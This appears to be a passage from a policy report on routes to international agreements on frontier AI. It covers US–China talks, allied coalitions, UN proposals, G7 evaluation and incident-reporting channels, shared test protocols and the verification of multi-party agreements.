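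A government that left the agreement would lose the right to operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. It would also have already told the other parties where its chips were. The NPT gave North Korea no comparable reason to stay.

Scher and colleagues would limit the number of decision-makers for two reasons. They expect the United States and China to dominate any AI agreement whatever its text says, and they think rules are easier to change when fewer governments have to consent. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, add a political reason for starting with two countries. They argue that Trump resists multilateral commitments but likes deals based on shared interests. They also argue that a United States less concerned with defending a liberal world order may find it easier to agree with China on a few catastrophic risks.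 Their case supports the first step of this route, but they do not explain how other countries would join.

Other countries would have good reason to object. In every member country, a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. A French company would therefore need permission for such a run from two foreign governments whose companies compete with it.

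Scher and colleagues reply that a coalition led by the two leading AI powers could attract nearly all other states, or suppress dangerous AI development in those that stayed out. But they concede that the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other strong states will join only if it serves their interests, and they leave the seats on the coalition's own council to negotiation. France might well demand a seat in return for joining, and every seat carries a veto. The council could stay small only if most of the countries the coalition needed were willing to join without a seat.

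The route also depends on the United States and China fearing superintelligence enough to stop building towards it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and they propose stages that begin with transparency and confidence-building. The incident channel of September 2026 would fit an early stage of that plan, though neither government has committed to a later one.

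### Allies first

At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, suggested a different order. They called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, bases her account on what two unnamed people told CNBC. Trump, President Emmanuel Macron of France and about a dozen technology executives attended. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum for testing models. Canada supported the coalition, but the lunch produced no binding commitment.

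The steps would probably resemble those of the FATF. A small group would agree on tests and safeguards, put them into national law, evaluate one another, and then press outsiders to follow. Allies already share intelligence, and the makers of the most important chips and chipmaking machines are based in their countries. The allies could begin without waiting for relations with China to improve.

A release rule among allies would restrain weaker developers such as Mistral but miss the leading open-weight models, which are Chinese. Supporters can answer that a large bloc sets standards that others find it convenient to meet, especially companies that want to sell in its markets. That answer is reasonable for testing standards but much weaker for release rules, because a company that gives its model away has less to lose from being shut out of a market.

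Whether the coalition could admit China later depends on what its founders want it for. If they want to preserve an American lead, admitting China would defeat the purpose. In April 2025, Brundage and Werner described Amodei as an advocate of a world in which only the United States has very advanced AI, and argued that such a lead could not last. If the founders want common tests, China could adopt the tests and then join.

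Earlier cases give mixed evidence on whether a coalition that starts without China can bring it in later. The missile regime turned China away, while the FATF admitted it in stages. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which Brundage and Werner say 58 countries have endorsed, but China has not. The United States, Britain and France jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China took the same position in Lima two years later, in a separate statement with the American president rather than by signing the allies' text. A coalition that wanted China to join eventually could base membership on what a government does rather than on its values, and create an observer status before anyone needed it.

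The larger obstacle in 2026 was a lack of American interest. The governments that signed a joint text on frontier AI that November included Canada and France but not the United States.

### The United Nations

On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the UN headquarters in New York. The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess it. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together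 when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026). The comparison overstates the proposal, because the IAEA has inspectors and a legal right to send them to most countries, while the signatories ask only that governments explore a body to "enable" verification. The signatories also don't say what the states should do once they have met. The Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the Call is not binding, specifies no thresholds and does not create an agency.

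Twenty-two leaders signed at the start, from twenty countries and the European Commission. They came from Europe, Africa, the Gulf, Central and Southeast Asia, Australia and North America, a wider spread than either of the first two routes could start with. However, the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries on the list. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country joined because the risks cross borders and governments must keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). A small state that cannot control where models come from has more to gain from such an appeal than a state that develops them.

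An institution could build on two UN bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which assesses evidence but does not recommend policy. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets yearly, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither covers military AI or can impose duties on governments. The United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The panel published a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control on the day of the Call, and Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed both the brief and the Call, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

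Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he instead wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against computer attacks, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. This could begin sooner, but it would do little about a developer with no business or staff in Europe or America. It also depends on two governments being willing to prosecute their most valued companies or those of an ally.

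Some of the signatories have also tried to move faster. Five of the governments behind the Call (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) joined France on 9 November in signing a shorter-term programme, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). They promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), which draws on a Canadian government statement, lists the other two commitments as accountability for everyone in the AI industry and better exchange of information, with early warning. It also names ten companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, but not Google or any Chinese developer.

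Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the participating developers agreed to disclose known risks and plan ways of interrupting their models, but that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power. The Call and the US–China dialogue both cover incident warnings and the exchange of testing practices, which would make it easier to join the two efforts later if Washington and Beijing wanted to.

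China has proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in July 2025 at a conference in Shanghai, the suggested site of its headquarters, and Xi promoted it at the APEC summit in South Korea that autumn. MacCarthy and Schonander still discussed it as a proposal in July 2026. China presents the organisation as a way to help developing countries share in AI, which responds to Qi Haotian's point that these countries fear safety rules will hold them back. But a body founded and hosted by China would lack the United States, just as a coalition led by Washington would lack China. A government could also join without accepting any limit on its developers.

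### What Washington and Beijing say they will accept

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI. Trump repeated the point at the 2026 APEC summit in his remark about "globalist regulation". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 does support cooperation among "likeminded nations", but it criticizes many international efforts for promoting burdensome rules or coming under the influence of Chinese companies.

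China's position is nearly the opposite. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China supported discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. It also opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", a description Beijing would readily apply to a coalition of American allies. Xi was not on Stubb and Støre's list, although the UN institution they requested is close to what China had already endorsed.

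Taken literally, these statements mean that Washington would reject a route through the United Nations and Beijing would reject one through an alliance. That leaves talks between the two governments, which both have already accepted, and measures that each country adopts under its own laws. A treaty with a two-member governing council might also avoid both objections, but Washington would have to accept a technical body with authority over American data centres, which is hard to distinguish from the centralised control that Kratsios rejected.

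Official positions can change quickly. In May, Bessent spoke of rolling out American practice to the world, and by September his government had agreed to a dialogue with China. But a plan that needs both governments to abandon their stated principles at the start is still less likely to succeed than one that doesn't.

### Shared statements first

Zheng Lefeng's proposal would require the least from both governments. In the collection that Chan opens, Zheng cites the Lima statement as proof that the two countries can agree about unacceptable risks even while they compete, while calling it "largely symbolic". The two would first agree on red lines and promote them in other forums. They would then ask the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue to take up misuse by non-state actors, clarify what each state must do to prevent it, and connect this work with existing efforts against terrorism.

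Qi, in the same collection, suggests that regulators in both countries could start by adopting similar limits on what models may tell users about chemical and biological weapons, holding small technical exchanges, and working through imagined crises together. Each measure would be useful by itself, so a failure in one would not undo the others. MacCarthy and Schonander's parallel approach is similar. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, expressed a similar view after the Paris meeting, calling for more exchange on risk assessment while stressing that countries could supervise models in different ways.

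The United States and China could take a shared statement to APEC or the G20, a group of large economies, since both countries belong to both forums. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to put AI high on its agenda and promote international standards. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to look for ways their initiatives could support each other in multilateral forums, though the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations.

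Statements of this sort are easy to sign because they require little of their signatories, which is also their weakness. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Both have since let their developers publish capable models without breaking a commitment, because neither had promised anything about releases.

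Zheng could reply that shared norms make rules easier to agree on, and point again to nuclear terrorism. A statement can also be useful in practice if its wording is precise enough to test. An evaluator could check a model against "No developer shall publish the weights of a model that can carry out the following attack without human help", even if the statement had no legal force, but could not do so with "AI must remain under human control". The wording that Washington and Beijing have produced so far, in Lima and Shenzhen, is also too vague to test.

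### A worked sequence for a release rule

The following sequence illustrates how these routes might combine in an agreement of kind B. Neither government has proposed it. It assumes that both have decided to restrict their own developers, which is the hardest part and which none of the routes can bring about.

The United States and China would first settle five things between themselves:

1. They choose the dangerous capabilities the rule covers, for example unaided attacks on computer networks and help with biological weapons.
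2. They agree on tests for each capability and on a limit. No developer may publish the weights of a model that exceeds it. The tests and the limit go into a technical list that the parties can change without amending the agreement.
3. Each government applies the rule to developers on its territory and to companies headquartered there.
4. If a developer outside the agreement publishes a model above the limit, either party may raise its own limit to that model's level. This removes the fear that restraint will let outsiders overtake them.
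5. Any government that puts the rule into law may join, and neither founder can refuse it.

The United States and China would leave other questions open so that later members had something to decide. These include the limit for the second year, the treatment of specialised biological tools, and who pays for testing in countries without an evaluation institute. Taiwan's status could also wait, because a release rule depends on developers rather than chip makers.

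The first invitation has to go out early enough. If a developer gains r points a year on the chosen test and its government needs T years to join, the members must invite that government while the developer is still at least

margin = r × T

points below the limit. The earlier example used Artificial Analysis's index and a limit of 40, with Mistral at 38. If Mistral gained 20 points a year and France needed a year to join, the margin would be 20 points, and France would have had to start long before. If France could apply the rule provisionally within two months, the margin would shrink to 3.3 points, and Mistral would still be inside it. France would therefore have to be at the table before the two founders signed. Developers also improve in jumps, so a prudent margin would be at least as large as the gain from one model to the next.

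Later invitations would follow from particular events.

| Event | Whom the members invite | What the newcomers help decide |
|---|---|---|
| A developer outside the agreement comes within the margin | Its government | The next year's limit |
| A developer near the limit moves its headquarters or its releases to a non-party state | The new host's government | How the rule treats subsidiaries and relocated companies |
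| Evaluators find a specialised biological tool above the agreed level | Governments of countries where laboratories build such tools, for the biological part only | The biological tests and who pays for them |
| Every government with a developer inside the margin has joined | All UN members | Help with evaluation and the duties of states that have no frontier developer |

This order combines parts of each route. The United States and China begin alone, then bring in the governments of other countries with capable AI developers. They go to the United Nations once the rule works and wide support matters more than new ideas. Washington would never have to accept a global regulator, and Beijing would get an agreement open to every country.

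The voting rule would need to change as more countries joined. At the 90% acceptance rate used earlier, a change to the technical list would pass only 35% of the time if all ten members had to agree. If it instead needed both founders and a simple majority of the ten, it would pass about 81% of the time, almost exactly as often as if the founders decided alone. The drawback is that two countries would hold a permanent privilege, which is what India disliked about the NPT. The founders could reduce this problem by letting the privilege expire after a fixed period unless the other members renewed it.

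How often the founders had to raise their limit under the fourth provision would show whether the sequence was working. If they raised it once, after a surprise from a developer nobody was watching, they could invite that developer's government and carry on. Several increases in a year would mean that they were sending invitations too late or that governments were declining them, and that they were only raising the limit to match what outsiders had already published.

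## What the G7's forums can contribute to checking frontier AI

A release rule needs test results that every member trusts. Someone has to choose the tests, get access to the models, run the tests and report the results to the other governments. The G7 countries already have much of the expertise to do this, because the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and France each have a public institute that evaluates AI models. The G7 has also started controls on missile exports and money laundering without a treaty. Its own work on frontier AI so far consists of a voluntary questionnaire for developers, several official texts and a plan for crisis exercises.

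### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process during its G7 presidency in 2023. The process produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, and later a reporting framework in which those organisations describe how they follow the code. The framework began operating in February 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, publishes their reports online.

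Each developer answers a long questionnaire in its own words. The original version covered seven areas: how the developer identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it tells the public about its models, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it marks AI-generated content, what safety research it supports, and how its work serves wider human interests. Anyone can read the answers, so a regulator can see whether a company claims to test if its models could help with biological weapons, and a customer can compare two suppliers.

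The OECD published answers from 19 organisations in April 2025. Answers from 31 organisations to a revised questionnaire, "Reporting Framework 2.0", followed on 2 October 2026, according to the Japanese news site article *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬 [Akinai], 2026). Each round included seven Japanese companies, so the number of other organisations doubled from 12 to 24.

Tunisie Focus' *Le groupe du G7 adopte une déclaration commune*, citing Le Monde, reported a higher count of 56 companies joining the Hiroshima process in May 2026, including Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Amazon. The two counts probably measure different things, because a company can join before it publishes any answers.

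Voluntary self-reporting of this kind is not verification. A developer can report that it tests every model for dangerous cyber capabilities before release without saying which tests it ran, how the model scored or whether a bad result ever delayed a release. The statement would be true whether the testing took three months or an afternoon. The framework gives nobody the right to ask for the underlying records, and developers can choose not to take part.

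The answers could still make verification easier, because they are public claims that others might check. The G7 could improve them by asking for each test's name and date, the model version, the number of attempts and the score, instead of general descriptions. With those details and access to the model, a public institute could repeat the test. Adding more participating organisations will not make the framework more useful for verification if their answers remain too general to check.

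The process also has a Friends Group of supporters, which consisted of 69 countries and the EU by August 2026. This gives the G7 a ready audience for any method it develops, but 春夏冬 points out that adding members does not by itself lead anyone to report.

### The May declaration and the Évian summit

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026 and recognised in their declaration that malicious actors might misuse AI for cyberattacks and for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They set no rules but promised discussions on making risk assessments easier to compare. The discussions would involve the OECD and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the new name of the network of AI safety institutes. Comparable assessments would be useful because companies may rate the same risk differently, one as "high" and another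 as "moderate".

The same declaration calls open AI "a cornerstone of technological leadership" and welcomes a common vocabulary for different degrees of openness. The ministers mentioned managing possible risks, but put more emphasis on helping people use open models. A rule of kind B that restricted open-weight releases would therefore conflict with a position all seven governments took in May. The vocabulary might still help the parties write such a rule, since they would have to define what counts as publishing a model.

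The G7 leaders met at Évian from 15 to 17 June. They adopted nine statements unanimously, according to Macron (2026) in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*. None was about frontier AI. The leaders' instructions on the subject take up one paragraph of a statement on economic growth. They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies. They also asked the G7's Cyber Expert Group to share more information "as appropriate" and identify good practices. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the growth statement.

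The G7 Cyber Expert Group brings together specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities. Its earlier work on AI was advisory. In a September 2025 statement, it encouraged governments to follow developments, work with companies and universities, and deal with new cyber risks early (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025).

The leaders at Évian went much further according to Bitter (2026), whose essay for the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, says they unanimously agreed to "impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" of AI models and algorithmic systems. These words are not in the growth statement or the May declaration. They may come from a summit text on another subject, such as children's safety online, and without the original they are not evidence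 that the G7 agreed to evaluate frontier models.

G7 finance ministers and central bank governors produced the clearest practical result. In October, on the sidelines of the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings in Bangkok, they agreed to hold tabletop exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis and decide what they would do at each point. The News International's *G7 finance leaders agree to simulate AI cyberattacks after IMF warning* reports that finance ministries and central banks will write the scenarios, that private banks may take part in some of them, and that the results should help authorities update their response manuals.

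An exercise might begin with an AI agent exploiting an unknown flaw in payment software that banks in four countries use. The organisers would tell one central bank, then record when each of the other authorities heard, who told them and whether they knew enough to act. If the fourth country heard nine hours later because two others had waited for legal advice, the members would know what to fix before a real attack. This is good preparation for an agreement of kind A, but it tests how governments respond and can't show whether a developer's safeguards work.

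### The American access order and the "trusted partners"

On 12 June, three days before the Évian summit opened, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models on national security grounds. Anthropic shut them down worldwide without advance notice, according to Bitter. The shutdown showed the other G7 members how easily they could lose access to American models. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the order more narrowly, as an instruction from Trump to block foreign nationals from the company's advanced models. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, but neither explains why it turned the models off for everyone.

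The order was meant to protect American security, but it affected allies as well as adversaries. Any foreign bank or ministry using the suspended models for defence lost access at the same time as foreign attackers did.

At Évian the leaders discussed a way around the restriction, a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models. They could use the models to strengthen their cyberdefences against rivals such as China. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the leaders and technology executives at their lunch on 17 June that EU access to the best models was in both sides' interest. She argued that the two economies already used each other's technology and that their financial systems were connected.

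The scheme made little visible progress after that, and the growth statement does not mention it. In his closing remarks, Macron announced a broader "platform for discussion and cooperation" among democracies to set common standards and exchange information on security. Ministers were to finish the work in September. Bitter writes that Macron expected progress on wider access to American models within weeks, but by early December no G7 government was publicly known to have named a trusted partner or published conditions for becoming one.

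Even a working scheme might not have helped with verification. A bank looking for flaws in its software needs only the model that ordinary customers use, or a somewhat less restricted version. To measure what malicious users could do with a model, an evaluator has to test it without some of its safeguards, make thousands of attempts and know something about how the developer trained it. The evaluator also has to be free to report results that the developer or its government dislikes, which a partner might hesitate to do if its access depends on the US government's goodwill.

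The June order also shows that any foreign testing programme depends on access that Washington can cut off. If that happens halfway through a British or Japanese institute's six-week evaluation, the result is worthless. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing that restrictions on customers do not apply to official evaluators, or by sending joint teams to run the tests in the United States. Foreign institutes could also write tests for their American counterpart to run and report on. Washington would find this last arrangement the easiest to accept, but the other governments would have to trust the American report of the results.

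### The October statement and the group that France wanted

France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held ministerial meetings in September and October to get G7 countries to set up a high-level group on frontier AI. The United States took part in the October meeting, which was held online on the 20th. France then published a chair's statement, which is the presidency's own account of the discussion and does not need the other governments' approval.

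Japan's communications ministry published a provisional translation of France's October statement, which 春夏冬 describes in detail. The statement separates risks that come from frontier models themselves from misuse by malicious actors. The first group covers cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The second covers cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The May declaration had mentioned design flaws and misuse but not loss of control. France issued the October text alone, so the addition does not show that all seven governments now regard loss of control as a concern.

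According to the statement, ministers discussed what developers could do to find and reduce risks at every stage, including before release. It calls for a converging approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about risks and incidents. It also proposes using existing institutions instead of building a new agency, and lists the Hiroshima framework, the network of evaluation institutes, an OECD working party and several international and European standards bodies.

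The statement names four G7 channels that already deal with part of the subject. The right-hand column below lists what each might handle in a hypothetical case where an AI agent attacks a bank from rented servers in another country.

| Channel | Who takes part | Its part in the imagined attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Officials working for the digital ministers | Questions to the developer about the model and its safeguards |
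| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies | Technical evidence, and a repair for the flaw |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber specialists from financial authorities, including finance ministries and central banks | Keeping payments running and warning other banks |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Part of the foreign ministries' track | Asking the country with the servers to act |

In such a crisis, each group would have information the others needed, and none would be in charge. The high-level group was one option for connecting them, especially when a serious development moved quickly and involved several of their areas.

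The G7 did not create the advanced AI safety initiative that France proposed. UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays a Politico Europe report, quotes Le Hénanff telling the French Senate that the United States wanted to follow its own approach, would not join a statement with the other six members, and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. An anonymous White House representative called the proposal a vaguely defined framework and said the administration was worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. The representative pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to bring government and industry together to speed up innovation and the safe release of models.

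The complaint about vagueness has some basis. Le Hénanff told senators that the group would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents, but the chair's statement describes a group for coordinating the G7's existing channels. Testing requires engineers, computing power and access to models, whereas a few senior officials who can reach one another quickly could handle coordination. A proposal for the coordinating body alone would have been harder to dismiss as bureaucracy, though Washington might have refused that too.

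Early reports made the meeting sound more successful. Jiji Press wrote the next day that the G7 had agreed to strengthen cooperation on AI safety and that ministers would consider common methods for assessing risks. That is compatible with Le Hénanff's account, but considering common methods is much less than adopting them.

France then got part of what it wanted outside the G7, through the Paris Call of 9 November, but the United States did not sign it. Under the call, evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results should go into a public directory, according to Libnanews. Such a directory would be more useful than the Hiroshima questionnaire, in which developers describe their own procedures.

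Le Hénanff planned to return to the subject with the G7 in December, the last month of France's presidency. The country holding the presidency shapes the agenda, calls the meetings and writes any chair's statement, so France could use that position to publish a text the United States would not endorse. In January 2027 the presidency passes to the United States, which turned down the high-level group and will then decide whether the G7 discusses it. No American plan for AI in the G7 that year is publicly known.

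### What the G7 can and cannot check

Verification requires each of the following functions. The G7 currently performs none of them, but it could take on some without acquiring legal powers.

| Function | What the G7 does now | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Common tests | Promises talks on comparing risk assessments | Could perform, through its members' institutes |
| Incident reports | Has channels, but no agreed trigger or deadline | Could perform, if members agree on what to report |
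| Access to models | Leaves it to national laws and developers' consent | Cannot compel; could arrange voluntary access |
| Inspection | Nothing | Cannot perform; has no inspectors or right of entry |
| Judging violations | Nothing, since it has no binding rules to break | Cannot rule on a breach; could publish peer reviews |
| Penalties | Nothing on AI | Cannot impose; could coordinate national measures |

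Incident reporting would be the quickest to improve. The Hiroshima questionnaire covers how a company handles incidents in general, but it isn't a way to tell governments that one has happened. For that, the members would need a short common form that records when someone noticed the incident, which model was involved, who controlled it, what the model did, which systems it reached, whether it was still active, and what help the sender wanted. The members would also have to agree on a deadline for reporting and on who may see the report. The form would have failed if officials still learned about incidents first from the news. The four existing channels could start using it without a high-level group, and the bank exercises would be a good place to test it.

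An institute in Tokyo can freely download and test the leading Chinese open-weight models, but it needs permission to examine the leading American closed models properly. Under the EU's AI Act, however, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model on the EU market to evaluate it, and can fine a provider that refuses. A developer can avoid this by withholding its strongest models from the EU, and neither the EU nor the G7 can make the US government allow their export.

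Inspection would be even harder for the G7, which has no permanent staff to send. Only national authorities, or a new body with their consent, could enter data centres to check a limit on training.

The G7 would face a conflict of interest if it tried to judge violations. Most frontier developers in its member countries are American, so the United States would often be deciding whether one of its own companies had broken the rules, and it could block a decision. Peer reviews with published ratings, like the FATF's, would put some pressure on a government without a formal verdict. That pressure works best on countries that worry about their reputation with investors, and the FATF has rarely applied it to large financial powers.

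The G7 has more experience with penalties. Its members coordinate sanctions on Russia, which each imposes under its own law, and at Évian they agreed to tighten them. They could also agree to exclude a developer from government contracts, or to stop cloud companies on their territory from hosting a forbidden model. They would first have to agree on a rule and on a way to establish that someone had broken it.

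### How a common test would work

Institutes in five countries can run what looks like the same test and get different results. To avoid this, they would have to go through roughly these steps:

1. They choose a capability, such as breaking into a corporate network without human help, and write tasks that measure it.
2. They fix the conditions, including the number of attempts, the tools and computing budget the model may use, and which safeguards the developer switches off.
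3. Each institute runs the test on the same version of the model without seeing the others' scores.
4. They compare results, track down any large difference and repeat the test if necessary.
5. They publish the conditions and the overall score, but keep the tasks secret so that developers cannot train on them.

The conditions in the second step can change the result more than one might expect. Suppose a model solves a certain task in 20% of attempts, and that an institute gives it k independent attempts and counts a single success as a pass. The chance that it passes is

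1 − (1 − 0.2)ᵏ

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 67% with five attempts, the number AISI allowed in its short cyber tasks, and 89% with ten. The same model could therefore fall below an agreed limit in Canada and above it in the UK if the two countries allow different numbers of attempts.

Running the test in several institutes also reduces the effect of chance. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 70 tasks and attempts each task once, the standard error of its score (how much the score typically varies by luck) is 0.5/√70, or about 6 percentage points. With an agreed limit of 55%, one institute would wrongly find the model above the limit about 20% of the time. If five institutes ran the test and pooled their results, the standard error would fall to 0.5/√350, or about 2.7 points, and the error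 rate to about 3%. A single institute could get the same precision by running the test five times, but the other governments would then have to trust that institute.

Britain and Canada have begun this kind of cooperation without waiting for the rest of the G7, renewing a partnership on AI security in October 2026. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) reproduces the announcement, in which the two governments promise compatible security standards, regular exchanges on evaluation methods and better information sharing. They will send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations. The American and British institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 shows that the United States will also work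 with an ally's evaluators when it sees a reason to.

These arrangements are easier to start than a G7 programme because only two governments have to agree, but their methods can diverge. If Britain and Canada settle on ten attempts per task while the United States and Japan settle on three, each pair will produce scores that the other cannot use. The G7 could prevent this without a high-level group or a treaty, and the promised talks on comparing risk assessments would be a natural place to do it.

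### Whether a small group is still useful

The October refusal is strong evidence against relying on the G7. One government was enough to stop the seven from agreeing on even a coordinating group, and that government also controls access to most of the models the group would examine. This weakens the usual argument for a small group, which is that its members trust one another and can decide quickly. The other six can act under another name, as some of them did in Paris, but they then lose the American institute's cooperation and any promise of access to American models.

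The G7's lack of legal powers matters less at this stage, because writing a test protocol or an incident form does not require them. National governments can later put either into law, as they did with the FATF's recommendations. Legal powers would become essential if a developer refused to cooperate, and the G7 could not solve that problem by itself.

China's absence is a harder problem. Bitter observes that the G7 has become a main forum for talks between rich economies and leading AI companies but excludes China, which weakens its claim to speak for the world. Macron also said the platform should help keep frontier models out of the hands of "authoritarian regimes", and the trusted partners scheme was partly meant to strengthen defences against China. So Beijing has little reason to accept verdicts from a body with that purpose.

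The G7 sometimes talks to China. On 11 June its members and partner countries held a videoconference with China on global economic imbalances, which Macron called the first of its kind in more than twenty years. During the APEC meetings in Shenzhen in November, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney told Xi how he thought an international framework on AI could develop. NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"* reports that he wanted cooperation to include at least monitoring methods and shared lessons from AI incidents.

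Carney's template is the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations to governments. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts on 22 September and said it would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). On 3 December he called the need for the board urgent, days after an apparent cyberattack on a government export-control system that affected about 125,000 documents. He did not confirm that the board would be set up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

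The history of the Financial Stability Board supports Canada's choice. The G7 founded its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis. In 2009, during a much larger crisis, the forum became the Financial Stability Board and added China and the other G20 countries not yet in it. A group that began with the G7 therefore brought China in without a treaty, and its recommendations are still not legally binding. But the change took ten years and a worldwide crisis. The Financial Stability Board also monitors financial systems that governments already supervise, whereas Solomon's board would test companies' products before they go on sale.

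Test methods can reach countries outside the G7's forums faster than membership can. China's national standards body belongs to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), one of the organisations in France's October statement, so Chinese experts could examine and change a test protocol submitted there. The secret tasks are a bigger difficulty, because China would not trust a score on questions that its rivals had written and would not show. Each side could instead write its own tasks under a shared protocol. To check whether the two sets were equally hard, each could run its own set on the same open-weight models, which neither needs the other's permission to use. If five models of different strengths each got similar scores on both sets, the two governments could compare later results without showing each other their tasks.

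## Verifying an agreement with more than two parties

Common tests would give governments comparable scores, but a score means little if the developer submitted the wrong model or is secretly training another one. Two governments can try to check for this by inspecting each other. That becomes impractical with nine or ten members, so the parties would probably need a common inspectorate, and rivals would have to let it into places they now guard closely.

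### What inspectors would look for

Under an agreement of kind A, inspectors need to know when a government learned of an incident and whether it warned the others in time. The evidence is mostly records, such as a developer's logs and its messages to a ministry, which a government can withhold to hide an incident. Adding members makes concealment harder. If each member has an independent 10% chance of noticing a concealed incident, one other member would catch 10% of them, and eight others would together catch about 57% (1 − 0.9⁸). The real gain would be smaller because allies rely on many of the same sources.

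Inspectors have more to confirm under Kind B. They have to check that the developer ran the agreed tests on the model it later released, reported the true score and kept the safeguards switched on. An open-weight model is easy to check after release, since anyone can download it and repeat the test. A closed model is harder to check, because the developer could submit a weaker version for testing and sell a stronger one.

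Kind C requires the most verification, because the parties have to establish that nobody anywhere is carrying out a forbidden training run. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must check that the declared uses of large amounts of computing power are what the operator claims, and that there are no undeclared uses, either in data centres they know about or in hidden ones.

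### Which methods are ready

The two fullest surveys of how to verify such an agreement are Baker and colleagues' working paper from the research organisation RAND, which had not been peer reviewed, and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Aaron Scher later worked on the MIRI draft treaty. Both studies assume that the cheater may be a government with a capable intelligence service, which is a much harder opponent than a company trying to save money.

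Physical inspection could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This shows how much computing power a site has, but not how it is used. When inspectors cannot find that out, they can insist that the operator switch the chips off, which is easy to confirm but expensive for the owner.

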